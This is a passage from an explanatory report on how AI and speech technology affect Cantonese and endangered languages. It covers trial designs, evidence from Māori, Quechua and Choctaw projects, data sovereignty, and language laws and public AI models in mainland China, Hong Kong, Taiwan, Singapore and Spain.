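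With the families' consent, the researchers would use small recorders to record a few ordinary days before the trial and after six, twelve and twenty-four months. The main outcome would be the share of the child's speech to relatives that was in Cantonese, excluding conversation with the app. The researchers would also note which language the parents used, so that they could identify when a child answered Cantonese in Putonghua, an early sign of the shift that UNESCO describes.

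The trial would need to be fairly large. The number of families in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s is how much families vary after allowing for their starting point. The other two numbers set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If d is 5 percentage points and s is 18, the formula gives about 203 families per group, or 609 in all. To allow for a fifth of them dropping out, the researchers would need to recruit about 760.

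A two-year trial could show whether an app changed what children spoke at home, but not whether they later raised their own children in Cantonese. It would also miss society-wide effects, such as a language losing prestige because nobody uses it with AI. To study those effects, researchers could compare many languages before and after good voice tools became available in each. They would need regular data on what young children speak at home, which China's census does not collect.

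## Have language models helped communities keep or revive a language?

There seems to be no documented case yet of a large language model giving an endangered language more speakers. Communities have had better results with simpler tools, such as speech recognisers, apps with prepared lessons and toys that play recordings.

Long-term immersion, in schools for children or language houses for adults, is the most effective way to produce fluent speakers, according to a report described by the University of Windsor. Immersion is expensive and depends on fluent speakers, who are scarce. A tool is therefore most useful if it saves those speakers time, gives learners something to do between meetings with them, or gives existing speakers more reasons to use the language.

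| Use | What it could do for vitality |
|---|---|
| Transcribing recordings | Free fluent speakers to teach, and give teachers real speech for their lessons |
| Making dictionaries and lessons | Let people start learning where there are few teachers |
| Giving learners practice | Increase the time they spend using the language |
| Offering services in the language | Give people who already speak it more occasions to use it |

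### Transcribing recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, has an archive of about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, recorded over more than 30 years, according to the magazine The Spinoff. The organisation has built its own speech recogniser, which IEEE Spectrum (2026) reports is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures count words, the recogniser gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and nearly one in five in mixed speech. That is accurate enough for searching an archive, and correcting a transcript should take less time than typing one from scratch. The figures don't show whether the recogniser has led more people to speak Māori.

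Most communities have no such archive or engineers. Meta released a free alternative in November 2025. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a speech recognition system covering more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before. Its accuracy depends heavily on how much transcribed speech it was trained on.

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages with an error rate below 10% |
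|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

With an 18% character error rate, only 37% of words would be entirely correct if words averaged five letters and errors fell at random. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, but someone would still have to correct much of the text.

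The type of speech also affects accuracy. One version of the model had an error rate of 2.9% on a collection made up mostly of religious texts and 20.3% on new recordings of people talking freely. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different languages, but a recording of an elder telling a story is more like the second set.

Speakers of a language Meta left out can add it by supplying a few transcribed recordings. The team tested this on 32 languages it had kept out of the training data. With ten examples, the error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. The 14.4% isn't directly comparable to the 18.0% for small languages in the training data, because half of the 32 were high-resource languages.

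General language models can also correct a speech recogniser's draft transcripts. In the West Frisian experiment described earlier, GPT-5.1 improved 54.9% of the sentences from unpublished texts and made 7.5% worse. About one in six of its edits introduced a new error, so a speaker would still need to check the result. This is the clearest case so far of a large language model being useful to a small language. But Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B, which a community could run on its own computers, barely helped even after fine-tuning, so a community would have to send its transcripts to OpenAI to get the better result.

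### Dictionaries and lessons

The strongest evidence that software can help learners comes from Peru, where nearly 4 million people speak Quechua as their mother tongue but many Indigenous children in towns no longer do. *Mobile-assisted indigenous language learning* (Näslund-Hadley, Hernández-Agramonte and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,464 pupils in 200 schools. Between August and December 2024, one group used an app that let them listen to Quechua, repeat it, record themselves and play games. Their teachers also received printed guides and specialist support.

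These pupils scored 0.137 standard deviations higher on a general Quechua test and 0.330 higher on a test matched to the app's content. A typical pupil would move from the 50th percentile to about the 55th on the general test and the 63rd on the matched one. The general test better indicates how much Quechua they could use outside the lessons.

The trial also measured use of the language, which few studies do. Pupils used more Quechua in public places (0.187 standard deviations) and with people outside the family (0.176). The effects were larger among those who had started with less Quechua. Their opinions of the language didn't measurably change.

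The trial tested the app, guides and teacher support together, so it can't show how much the app contributed. It also lasted only five months, and the reported increases in Quechua use were outside the family. No one knows yet whether these children will speak Quechua to their own children. Still, the trial provides much better evidence than exists for any chatbot, and it used prepared lessons about school, playtime and home.

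Projects that use language models to help keep or revive a language have mostly reported what they built or plan to build. *A Chatbot for Endangered Language Research* (Cuadros, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a dictionary and a grammar, then writes answers from what it finds. The abstract reports no test with learners. Calgary Journal (2026) reported that a cultural chatbot for Chapleau Cree First Nation in Canada was still being built in July 2026.

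In Greece, Microsoft's Lingua programme is supporting four projects, including work on Romani and on Tsakonian, an endangered relative of modern Greek. Organisers presented the projects in September (HuffPost Greece, 2026), but no results have been published yet.

### Practice for learners

A chatbot could be most useful to learners who rarely meet a fluent speaker. Brixey and Traum (2025), in *Does a code-switching dialogue system help users learn conversational fluency in Choctaw?*, tested one for Choctaw, an endangered Indigenous language of the United States. They first tried large language models, but these often wrote ungrammatical Choctaw, so the researchers wrote the replies by hand and used an older kind of program to choose among them.

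Twenty-three learners chatted with a chatbot about animal stories for up to 15 minutes. One version of the chatbot used only Choctaw and the other mixed in English. One person gave up in frustration after six minutes. On 12 vocabulary questions, the average number of correct answers rose by 1.5 in the Choctaw-only group and 1.36 in the mixed group. Some of the gain may not have come from the chatbot, because there was no group without one, and learners took the same test twice and were encouraged to keep a dictionary to hand.

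Children in the United States are also building small robots, called SkoBots, that speak their Indigenous languages. Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, invented the robot and has mentored hundreds of Native American children, according to NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026). The robot sits on a child's shoulder and can answer "What is bear?" with *makwa*, the Ojibwe word. Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old in Michigan, programmed his to answer three questions.

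A SkoBot plays a recording when it recognises a trigger word, so it can't invent Ojibwe, but it also can't hold a conversation. Boyer wants to get children interested in the language, not to replace speakers, and NPR gives no measure of how much the children learn. Hoy's mother says he has been teaching her new things, which is hopeful but only one family's experience.

Learners of Māori can practise pronunciation with Te Hiku's Rongo app, which ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes as an attempt to restore the language's native sound. The University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) announced three years of funding to develop a more ambitious tool that would give learners personal feedback as they speak, but the funding is not yet evidence that the tool works.

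### Chatbots that teach errors

Boyer told NPR that she has seen ChatGPT invent words in Anishinaabemowin, the group of languages that includes Ojibwe. Michael Sherbert, a researcher and member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, gives the same warning in CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026). Sherbert adds that a model asked for an elder's story may make up the teaching as well as the words.

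*AI* (2024), a post from ALTLab, a language technology group at the University of Alberta, describes asking ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs, with definitions and example sentences. ChatGPT readily produced a list. The writer calls such output "gibberish" and worries that anyone could ask for a thousand verbs. Sellers have already offered learners AI-written books of this kind, including one on Ojibwe verbs that Anishinabek News warned about in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*.

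These examples come from people who know the languages. They are not measured error rates, and current models may do better than those of 2024. The risk is greatest for beginners. A Cantonese speaker will notice if a chatbot uses the wrong word for "thank you", but someone learning Cree alone may memorise an invented verb and discover the mistake only when an elder doesn't understand it.

Sherbert argues that systems built on material a community has verified are much less likely to make things up. This is plausible, because such a system can look up a word instead of guessing it. But Sherbert is an ethical adviser to Kama AI, the company building the Chapleau Cree chatbot, and a trial with learners would be more persuasive.

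### Services for people who already speak the language

Speakers of a small language have little reason to use it with a phone that doesn't understand it. The record consists mainly of product launches. Google has introduced a New Zealand voice for its maps that pronounces Māori place names correctly, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. The voice may teach drivers to say "Whangārei" properly, but it still gives directions in English rather than Māori.

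A computer-generated voice from the University of Waikato reads whole Māori sentences aloud in the dialect of the Waikato and Maniapoto tribes. In the university's *A voice for the future*, the researcher Te Taka Keegan explains that a respected authority on Māori recorded thousands of sentences for it. The voice is hard to tell from the original speaker's, so anyone with the model could make that person appear to say anything. Keegan has not released it publicly, and he told IEEE Spectrum that its guardianship should rest with the speaker's three tribes, not the university.

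### Who should control language data?

Data sovereignty is the claim that a community should control how others collect and use data about it, including its language. The best-known statement of what this requires is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- **Collective benefit:** the community should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community should decide who may use the data and how.
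- **Responsibility:** users should be able to show how their work supports the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

They complement the earlier FAIR principles for making scientific data easy to find and reuse. A collection of recordings can meet the FAIR standard even if the community never agreed to share it.

Te Hiku puts similar ideas into a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent. Contributors keep ownership, and the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Under the version of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* that covers its transcription service, anyone who submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the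 software. An ordinary open-source licence would let anyone reuse the tools, including for purposes that Māori oppose.

Individual consent may not be enough. The Spinoff quotes the view that information about a family or tribe belongs to the group, since many people hold it at once. On that view, one speaker can't give a company permission to use a traditional story, even if the speaker made the recording.

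Communities are also wary because of their history. Boarding schools in the United States punished Indigenous children for speaking their languages, and many of those children later didn't pass those languages on. Their descendants may reasonably object if a company now profits from what survives. Boyer fears that putting accurate material into commercial models gives away sacred information. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports that Māori experts in New Zealand have warned of a new digital colonisation.

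Companies are also approaching communities with AI tools for language revival. *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with two language organisations, offers ten questions to ask before giving companies access to language resources. Not everyone wants to refuse, and the Calgary Journal found that opinions about AI differ from one First Nation to another.

Keren and colleagues argue for openness. They say that leaving a language out of speech technology is also a choice with consequences, because it leaves old recordings unsearchable and may push young people toward languages that work on their phones. Free models also let a community build tools without much expertise or computing power. If the data stay closed, the products most people use will probably keep handling the language badly.

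This argument matters most for communities without Te Hiku's resources. Te Hiku hopes to help them through a seven-year project called Papa Reo. *Teaching the machines to speak*, in Indigenous Business Review, describes it as a platform on which smaller communities could build tools and keep control of their data. It is not yet clear how many will be able to.

Both sides rely partly on predictions. Keren and colleagues cite Kornai for the claim that a lack of technology speeds up language loss, but nobody has measured that effect. The harms that communities fear from release are also hard to measure. A community can open a closed archive later, but it can't recall recordings that thousands of people have downloaded, which favours caution. It is urgent to record the last fluent elders, but the recordings can usually be published later.

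Communities can also treat some materials differently from others, because a list of place names carries much less risk than a copy of someone's voice or a ceremonial story. Google worked on its map voice with the Māori Language Commission, which will initially act as guardian of the Māori word list, with a wider group of custodians to follow. This gave a widely used product correct pronunciation without giving the list away, although the only account of the arrangement is Google's own.

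### Consent for Cantonese data

Cantonese has no equivalent of a tribe that could act as guardian of its data. Its 85 million speakers live under several governments, and no single body could claim to represent them all. Consent has to come from the people and organisations that produced each source, and their interests differ.

Web fiction raises the most obvious problem, because its writers may earn money from their stories and may not want their work to train a model that could compete with them. Cheng and colleagues used 6,819 works. Paying the writers even US$10 a work would cost about $68,000, more than eight times the estimated cost of GPU time for CantoneseLLM v2.

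Forum posts and restaurant reviews are harder to license because they have many authors, who often use pseudonyms. Someone who posted a review ten years ago could hardly have agreed to its use in training a language model. Removing names would protect the authors' privacy, but they still wouldn't have consented.

Public broadcasts are a better candidate for release, because taxpayers have already paid for them. A broadcaster could publish transcripts first and set stricter terms for the audio, since callers to a radio programme never agreed to let anyone copy their voices.

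Volunteer dictionaries could help with pronunciation, one of the models' clearest weaknesses. Words.hk, which Chaak-ming Lau helped to found, gives Jyutping romanization and example sentences for Cantonese words. Its contributors presumably want more people to use good Cantonese, but some may object to a company selling their work. Banning commercial use may not be a simple answer, because the line between commercial and non-commercial work is unclear. Votee, which sells Cantonese models, paid for the computing behind the academic CantoneseLLM v2. A dictionary could instead allow both kinds of use if developers credit it and share their corrections.

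The argument for openness is stronger for Cantonese than for most endangered languages. Large companies already have models that write Cantonese, and one of the main risks is that those models drift toward standard written Chinese. Withholding good Cantonese text would do little to stop the companies from building such models and could make the drift worse. Te Hiku's ban on surveillance is still relevant because a speech recogniser that works on casual Cantonese could also be used to monitor phone calls, and developers who release one freely have little power to prevent that use.

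## What do mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan require and fund?

Mainland China requires Putonghua in most public settings, but it also pays for recordings of the dialects that Putonghua is replacing. Hong Kong has no law promoting Cantonese, though it funds language models that handle it. Taiwan gives Taiwanese and Hakka the same legal standing as Mandarin, but many families had stopped passing them on before the law existed.

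### The mainland's language law

A revised Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language took effect on the mainland on 1 January 2026. It regulates the "national common language", which it defines as Putonghua and standardised characters, which are mostly simplified. Wei (2025) prints the 2000 text beside the new one in *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)*. Four articles matter most for language technology.

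| Article | What it provides | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The state promotes the digital and "intelligent" development of the common language | This clause is new |
| 15 | The common language is the basic language of broadcasting, film, public signs, advertisements, packaging, online programmes, online games and other online publications | The online items are new |
| 17 | When software, public-service websites or apps use the common language, they must follow the national standards for it | The rule already covered software but now includes public websites and apps |
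| 18 | People may use dialects in four cases | Almost nothing |

The four cases in Article 18 are:

- officials who genuinely need a dialect to do their work;
- radio and television broadcasts that the national or provincial broadcasting authority has approved;
- opera, film, television and other art forms that need dialect;
- publishing, teaching and research that genuinely need it.

The law does not ban a model that understands or writes Cantonese. Article 17 sets standards for the common language, so it governs how a program writes 現在 ("now") in standard Chinese, but it does not require the program to replace the Cantonese equivalent, 而家. The fourth exception appears to cover a university that collects Cantonese text for research, and the word "basic" in Article 15 leaves room for other languages alongside Putonghua.

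A web series in Cantonese probably qualifies as an art form, but a game with Cantonese dialogue might not. The first exception applies to officials, and it is unclear whether it covers a city government's chatbot. Supporting regulations may settle such questions. According to China Daily's *Legislation revised on spoken, written Chinese usage* (2025), an official said these regulations would follow and would include Putonghua standards for staff in tourism and transport.

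The penalties are fairly mild. The authorities first order a correction. If an organisation refuses, they can warn or publicly criticise it and discipline the people responsible. Other laws may add penalties. A September 2025 draft also provided for further punishment in serious cases, but the legislature removed that clause.

The law could still reduce the amount of Cantonese online. A studio that isn't sure whether an exception covers its game can record in Putonghua to be safe. Each such decision would leave later models less Cantonese speech and fewer Cantonese scripts to learn from. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening, and the law is less than a year old.

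According to China Daily, the legislature said it revised the law to keep up with digital technology. As political background, NPC Observer's *China Amends Common Language Law to Expand Mandarin Use* reports that President Xi Jinping regards a common language as the key to getting all ethnic groups to identify with the nation, the Communist Party and its form of socialism. It also notes that the revision adds a "sense of community for the Chinese nation" to the law's aims.

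There is also a practical case for a common language. Xinhua's *China revises law on standard spoken, written Chinese language* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the population can communicate in Putonghua. In a country of 1.4 billion, that could leave nearly 280 million people who can't, and who may struggle to find work or deal with officials outside their home region.

### Why Tibetan and Cantonese come under different rules

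The mainland government recognises 56 ethnic groups. The Han make up about 92% of the population, and officials count Cantonese as a dialect of Chinese, the Han language. Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian belong to recognised minorities, and Chinese law treats them as separate languages.

Article 9 of the language law retains an older guarantee that every ethnic group may use and develop its own language. It leaves the details for minority languages to the Constitution and the law on regional autonomy. Article 10 of the autonomy law makes local autonomous governments responsible for guaranteeing that freedom, according to the English translation in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *china autonomy law*. Most Cantonese speakers are Han, so they have no comparable claim for Cantonese. Legally, they have only the exceptions in Article 18 of the language law.

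A reader of Language Log's *Language Policy at the Chinese National People’s Congress (NPC)* (2026) asked whether Chinese policy distinguishes minority languages from Chinese languages other than Mandarin. Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied that the government wants neither. He may be right about the direction of policy, but the law treats the two groups differently, and promoting them carries different political risks. Someone who campaigns for Tibetan schooling can be charged with separatism, which is much less likely to happen to someone who posts Cantonese comedy.

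Minority languages now come under a second law as well. The National People's Congress adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions, as Dang (2026), in *China*, reported for the German broadcaster DW. It took effect on 1 July. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, gives the full text, and its Article 15 deals with language:

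- Schools and other educational institutions must use the common language as their basic language of teaching.
- The state promotes the learning of Putonghua by children before they start school.
- Official documents in a minority language must also have a version in the common language.
- Where a public sign uses both, the common language must be more prominent.
- The state respects and safeguards the learning and use of minority languages, and supports their standardisation and digital development.

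The rule on schools first appeared in the second draft of this law. The revised language law has a similar rule and drops the old exception for cases where another law provides otherwise. Dropping that exception matters because the 1984 autonomy law explicitly provided for education in minority languages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026).

The government presents this as a balance. Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), an explainer from the state news agency, argues that Putonghua gives minorities better access to education and jobs, and that many other countries have promoted a common language. It quotes a Tibetan graduate who felt confident speaking standard Chinese in a job interview and still speaks Tibetan with colleagues and customers. A school administrator in Lhasa says pupils there come from all over Tibet and speak different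 Tibetan dialects, so they need a common language.

Both examples are believable, and bilingual people often have better job prospects. But the school in Lhasa teaches Tibetan as a subject, which is different from teaching science or history in Tibetan. The explainer also gives no figures on how many young children speak Tibetan at home, which would best show whether the balance is working.

Eight United Nations human rights experts wrote to the Chinese government in April 2026. ISHR, a human rights organisation, summarises their letter in *UN experts warn new ‘ethnic unity’ law in China* (2026). The experts objected that the rule on schools would restrict education in minority languages. They also feared that officials could use another article to punish parents who teach their children only about their own culture, language or religion.

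Article 20, the one the experts had in mind, tells parents to bring up children to love the Communist Party and the nation, and forbids them to instil ideas "detrimental" to ethnic unity. It doesn't mention language or stop parents from speaking Uyghur at home. The experts are concerned that the law never defines what undermines ethnic unity, so local officials can decide. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that promoting minority languages already carries great risk and that the law could criminalise it further. In June the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for the law's repeal, according to *UN Human Rights Chief Calls on China to Repeal Ethnic Unity Law* in Tibet Express, an exile news site.

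The concern about schools has a precedent in Inner Mongolia. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that parents and pupils there protested and boycotted classes when the authorities increased teaching in Chinese in 2020, and that the government then removed ethnic Mongolian officials it considered insufficiently committed to the policy.

Article 15 of the new law could therefore improve a language's digital presence while weakening its vitality. The state may pay for Tibetan fonts, scanned manuscripts and perhaps a Tibetan language model, while Tibetan children spend their school day in Putonghua. Language Log quotes an analysis with much the same criticism, that supporting digitisation keeps languages from being forgotten but does not protect their everyday use.

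Article 31 of the law explicitly supports using AI in exchanges between ethnic groups. It also requires companies that run online services to stop users from spreading content that undermines ethnic unity, and to report such content. A company that offers a Uyghur chatbot or forum would need staff or software able to judge what people write in Uyghur. Some companies may find it safer not to offer the service.

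### Recording and recognising dialects on the mainland

The Chinese government has also paid for one of the world's largest surveys of dialects, the Chinese Language Resources Protection Project, which the Ministry of Education and the State Language Commission began in 2015. By the ministry's count, the first phase covered 1,712 places and produced more than ten million audio and video files. At a typical place, fieldworkers recorded a speaker reading about 1,000 characters, 1,200 words and 50 sentences. They also recorded some stories and conversation.

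These word lists are well suited to comparing how people in neighbouring towns pronounce the same character, and they could also help models with Cantonese pronunciation. They would do little to teach a model to write, because there are only 50 sentences per place and the same sentences are chosen everywhere. Kornai's findings on archives also suggest that recordings of a dialect do not show that it is in good health.

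Speech recognition has attracted more commercial interest. China Telecom, a state-owned company, released a recogniser in 2024 that handles 30 dialects, including Cantonese. It first trained the recogniser on 300,000 hours of untranscribed speech, which reduces the need for scarce written dialect. Private companies such as iFlytek and Alibaba also offer dialect recognition. Older people who never became comfortable in Putonghua are an obvious market for these products.

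Such tools easily comply with the language law, especially if they turn spoken dialect into standard written Chinese. A grandmother in Guangzhou can then ask in Cantonese for a bus timetable, while the company still stores and displays standard text. This would help her but would not add to the supply of written Cantonese.

The state records dialects and tolerates or funds software that understands them, but Article 6 commits it to developing AI only for the common language. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *China’s official common language gains further strength against minority languages*, promoting the common language officially takes precedence over diversity in the policy as a whole.

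### Does the mainland law apply in Hong Kong?

Under Hong Kong's Basic Law, mainland laws apply in the city only if they are listed in Annex III. The annex lists laws on matters such as nationality, the national flag and national security, but not the language law. A Hong Kong broadcaster therefore needs no permission to use Cantonese, and a Hong Kong developer doesn't have to follow the mainland's standards for characters. Macau has a similar arrangement.

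Under Article 21 of the ethnic unity law, the state supports education in both cities about the history and culture of the Chinese nation, but the article does not specify which language schools should use.

The mainland can still influence Hong Kong's language technology through its products. Hong Kong developers often start from models that Alibaba or DeepSeek build mainly for mainland users. Those models' defaults, such as simplified characters, can reach Hong Kong even if no law there requires them.

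### Hong Kong's publicly funded models

The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) builds the city's main publicly funded language models. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) leads the center under InnoHK, a government research programme, according to HKUST's *Annual Report 2024-2025*.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The centre opens |
| February 2025 | It releases its first model, HKGAI V1 |
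| November 2025 | HKChat, a chatbot app for the public, appears in a test version |
| June 2026 | HKGAI V3 replaces the earlier model |

Annie Lab describes V1 as a version of DeepSeek's model that HKGAI adapted to Hong Kong. It supports Cantonese, Putonghua and English, and could answer questions about cinema times or the structure of the government, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils HKGAI V1 A milestone in local AI development*. The centre also makes HKPilot, which helps civil servants process documents, and LexiHK, which gives government departments legal support.

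For this model, "local" covers values and regulations as well as language. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *HKGAI-V1*, call the model "sovereign" and describe it as part of a plan for AI that reflects the region's values. At the launch of V3, the centre's director, Guo Yike, said that a model must be aligned with local regulations and societal values, and that "localization and security compliance" now matter more than technical scores (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong updates its first homegrown AI model*, China Daily). A model could meet those requirements and still write poor Cantonese. It could also decline to discuss parts of Hong Kong's history, even if its Cantonese were good.

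The developers say they have put the city's "cultural DNA" into V3 so that it expresses ideas more like local people do. The figures they gave at the launch were that the model's agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can run for up to 28 hours without stopping, and that it compresses tokens more than ten times as efficiently as before. Neither figure shows whether V3 writes 佢哋 or 他們 for "they" when someone asks a question in Cantonese.

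There seems to be no published independent test of Cantonese in any HKGAI model. The best-known apparent evidence, the viral video described earlier, shows Doubao's poor Cantonese and has nothing to do with HKGAI. The video opened with Hong Kong's chief executive announcing plans for AI, so some viewers took the chatbot for the government's new product. One complained that three billion dollars "just fell into the sea". Annie Lab looked at an early version of HKChat and found no sign that the app could hold a spoken conversation.

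Researchers could run a proper test without much difficulty by starting with HKCanto-Eval and then having Hong Kong readers check whether long answers stay in Cantonese. However, HKCanto-Eval's sponsor, Votee AI, sells competing models. HKGAI plans to release V3 as open source under the name ClawNet. If the release includes the model's parameters, outsiders could run such tests without the centre's help.

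The "three billion" in the viewer's complaint is probably the HK$3 billion that the government set aside in October 2024 to subsidise computing for AI projects over three years. By the middle of 2026 the scheme had approved nearly HK$1.4 billion for more than 30 projects, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development* (2026). One is HKGAI's "Hong Kong Audio Foundation Model", which may improve how AI handles spoken Cantonese. The other titles cover subjects such as medical scans, climate, policing and banking, and none of the 31 on the bureau's list mentions Cantonese.

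That doesn't prove neglect, since a bank's chatbot may also need good Cantonese. But a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be what holds Cantonese models back. By the earlier estimate, the GPU time for CantoneseLLM v2 would cost about HK$62,000, less than one ten-thousandth of the subsidies already approved. Good text is much scarcer, so public money could do more for the language by paying for transcripts and licences that every developer could use.

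### The closure of a Cantonese advocacy group

Hong Kong's government supports software that uses Cantonese, but campaigning for the language there has become riskier. Andrew Chan founded Societas Linguistica Hongkongensis (港語學) in 2013 to promote Cantonese and oppose its replacement by Putonghua in Chinese lessons. He closed it on 28 August 2023.

Chan said that six days earlier, national security police had searched his former home, where members of his family lived. He said they told him that a short story on the group's website broke the national security law and asked him to remove it. The story, an entry in the group's 2020 writing competition, is about a young man who returns to Hong Kong in 2050 and looks for traces of the city his parents left. Chan said he was closing the group to protect his family and former members.

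On this account the police objected to the story's politics, and the case doesn't show that promoting Cantonese is illegal in Hong Kong. Millions of people speak it without difficulty, including officials and judges. But a group that encourages people to write in Cantonese can't control what they want to write about. Since 2023 the organisers of a competition, dictionary or online archive have had reason to screen contributions or avoid publishing them, and these volunteer projects produce the careful written Cantonese that models lack. The amount of text lost this way is hard to estimate because nobody can count the stories that people decided not to publish.

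### Taiwan's national languages

Taiwan's government once did more to suppress local languages than Hong Kong's ever has. After 1945 it promoted Mandarin, and for decades schools punished children for speaking anything else. It has since reversed that policy. The National Languages Development Act, in force since January 2019, makes all the natural languages of Taiwan's ethnic groups, as well as Taiwan Sign Language, national languages. In practice these include Mandarin, Taiwanese (a form of Hokkien, a Chinese language from Fujian), Hakka and the Indigenous languages.

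The act gives these languages equal status and forbids discrimination against their speakers. It requires the government to prioritize those at risk, survey their use regularly and build a public database of them. Since 2022, schools have had to offer them in the compulsory curriculum, up to and including senior high school. The cabinet promised at least NT$30 billion (about US$1 billion) for national languages over five years. Everyday services also use these languages, and a Language Log reader described public announcements in Hokkien and Hakka as well as Mandarin.

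Taiwanese has much stronger legal support than Cantonese has anywhere, yet it is weaker among the young than Cantonese is in Hong Kong. In Taiwan's 2020 census, about 32% of people named Taiwanese as their main language, compared with 66% for Mandarin. About two-thirds of people over 65 mainly used Taiwanese, but only a small minority of children did. One or two lessons a week are unlikely to reverse that if parents speak Mandarin at home. It is too early to judge how the act will affect the language today's pupils speak to their own children.

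Taiwan's government has funded a general language model, TAIDE, first released publicly in 2024. That version was Meta's Llama adapted mainly to the Mandarin used in Taiwan and to Traditional characters. Like Taiwan-LLM, it therefore supports Taiwan's written Mandarin more than the Taiwanese language.

Taiwanese is written in Chinese characters, in two kinds of Roman spelling, and in a mixture of characters and Roman letters. This causes a problem that Cantonese developers would recognise, because a model trained on one form of a word may not connect it with another. The language's name, for example, may appear as 台語 or *Tâi-gí*. In 2024 Bo-Han Lu and colleagues took a Llama model already adapted to Traditional Chinese and trained it further on a small amount of Taiwanese text, which improved its translation. They then used the model to convert text from the other systems into characters,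 and training on the converted text improved the results again.

Cantonese developers could copy that method to reconcile spellings such as 畀 and 俾 for "give". But converting all Taiwanese text into characters makes it look more like Mandarin, and writers who prefer Roman spelling, which has a literary tradition going back to the nineteenth century, may not want software to choose the script for them.

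In 2022 Meta demonstrated a system that translates between spoken English and spoken Hokkien, in an attempt to avoid writing altogether. Its researchers used Mandarin as an intermediate language to create training examples. This is a sensible way to work around a shortage of transcripts, although it could bring Mandarin wording into the Hokkien.

Hakka has fewer speakers and several regional varieties with different tones, so each recording is useful to fewer people. The Hakka Affairs Council, a government body with its own budget, has paid for a Hakka text corpus and a speech database, which developers used in a public speech-recognition contest in 2023. Neither Hong Kong nor Guangdong has a similar public body for Cantonese, and private companies and volunteers have had to do most of that work.

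## What have other governments tried, and has it worked?

Some public spending on language technology has led to tools on people's devices. Microsoft built an Icelandic speech recogniser using data that Iceland's government had paid for and given away. No government seems to have shown that such spending increased the number of speakers, and few have published much about who uses the resulting tools.

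### Public models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, released its first SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages in November 2023. The S$70 million (about US$52 million) initiative behind it also paid for a second family of models and was planned to last two years, according to A*STAR, a government research agency.

The team trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, but later versions start from other developers' models. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists four: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss public model. For the Qwen version, the team used more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens, so the regional text was less than 0.3% of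 the total. This version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and scored highest on AI Singapore's own test among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters.

The data and tests have outlasted the first model. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* reports that the organisation has released over 1 trillion tokens of regional text, which any developer can use.

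It is harder to find out how many people SEA-LION has helped. In February 2026 a member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked which indicators the government used to judge the programme. The digital ministry's reply, MDDI (2026), gave no figures, but it named the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian company GoTo as users and mentioned the skills local engineers had gained.

A version described in 2025 supports 11 languages, all of them official somewhere in the region. AI Singapore relies on local partners to build models for smaller languages. In October 2026, GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). These four languages are closer to Cantonese's position because their speakers also live with a national standard language.

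Spain has a public family of models called ALIA, which covers Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Government of Spain (2025) set out €5 million for Basque, and the Basque government would add €5.5 million. The plan runs to 2028, according to Agence Bretagne Presse's *L'intelligence artificielle apprendra le basque* (2026). The Government of Spain spent €3.4 million on the Galician work.

ALIA's main model came out in January 2025, but the version trained to follow instructions arrived only that December, according to the Government of Spain's *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025). The government has planned pilots at the tax agency and in diagnosing heart failure, according to AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but there seem to be no published results.

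Latxa, a Basque university project, shows that a local model may keep its lead only briefly. Julen Etxaniz and colleagues built the first version in 2024 by training Llama further on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. The blogger xezpeleta, in *Which language model performs best in Basque?* (2026), considers that no open-weight model handled Basque decently before then. By May 2026, xezpeleta was asking whether new general models had caught up, and the Latxa team had moved to Qwen.

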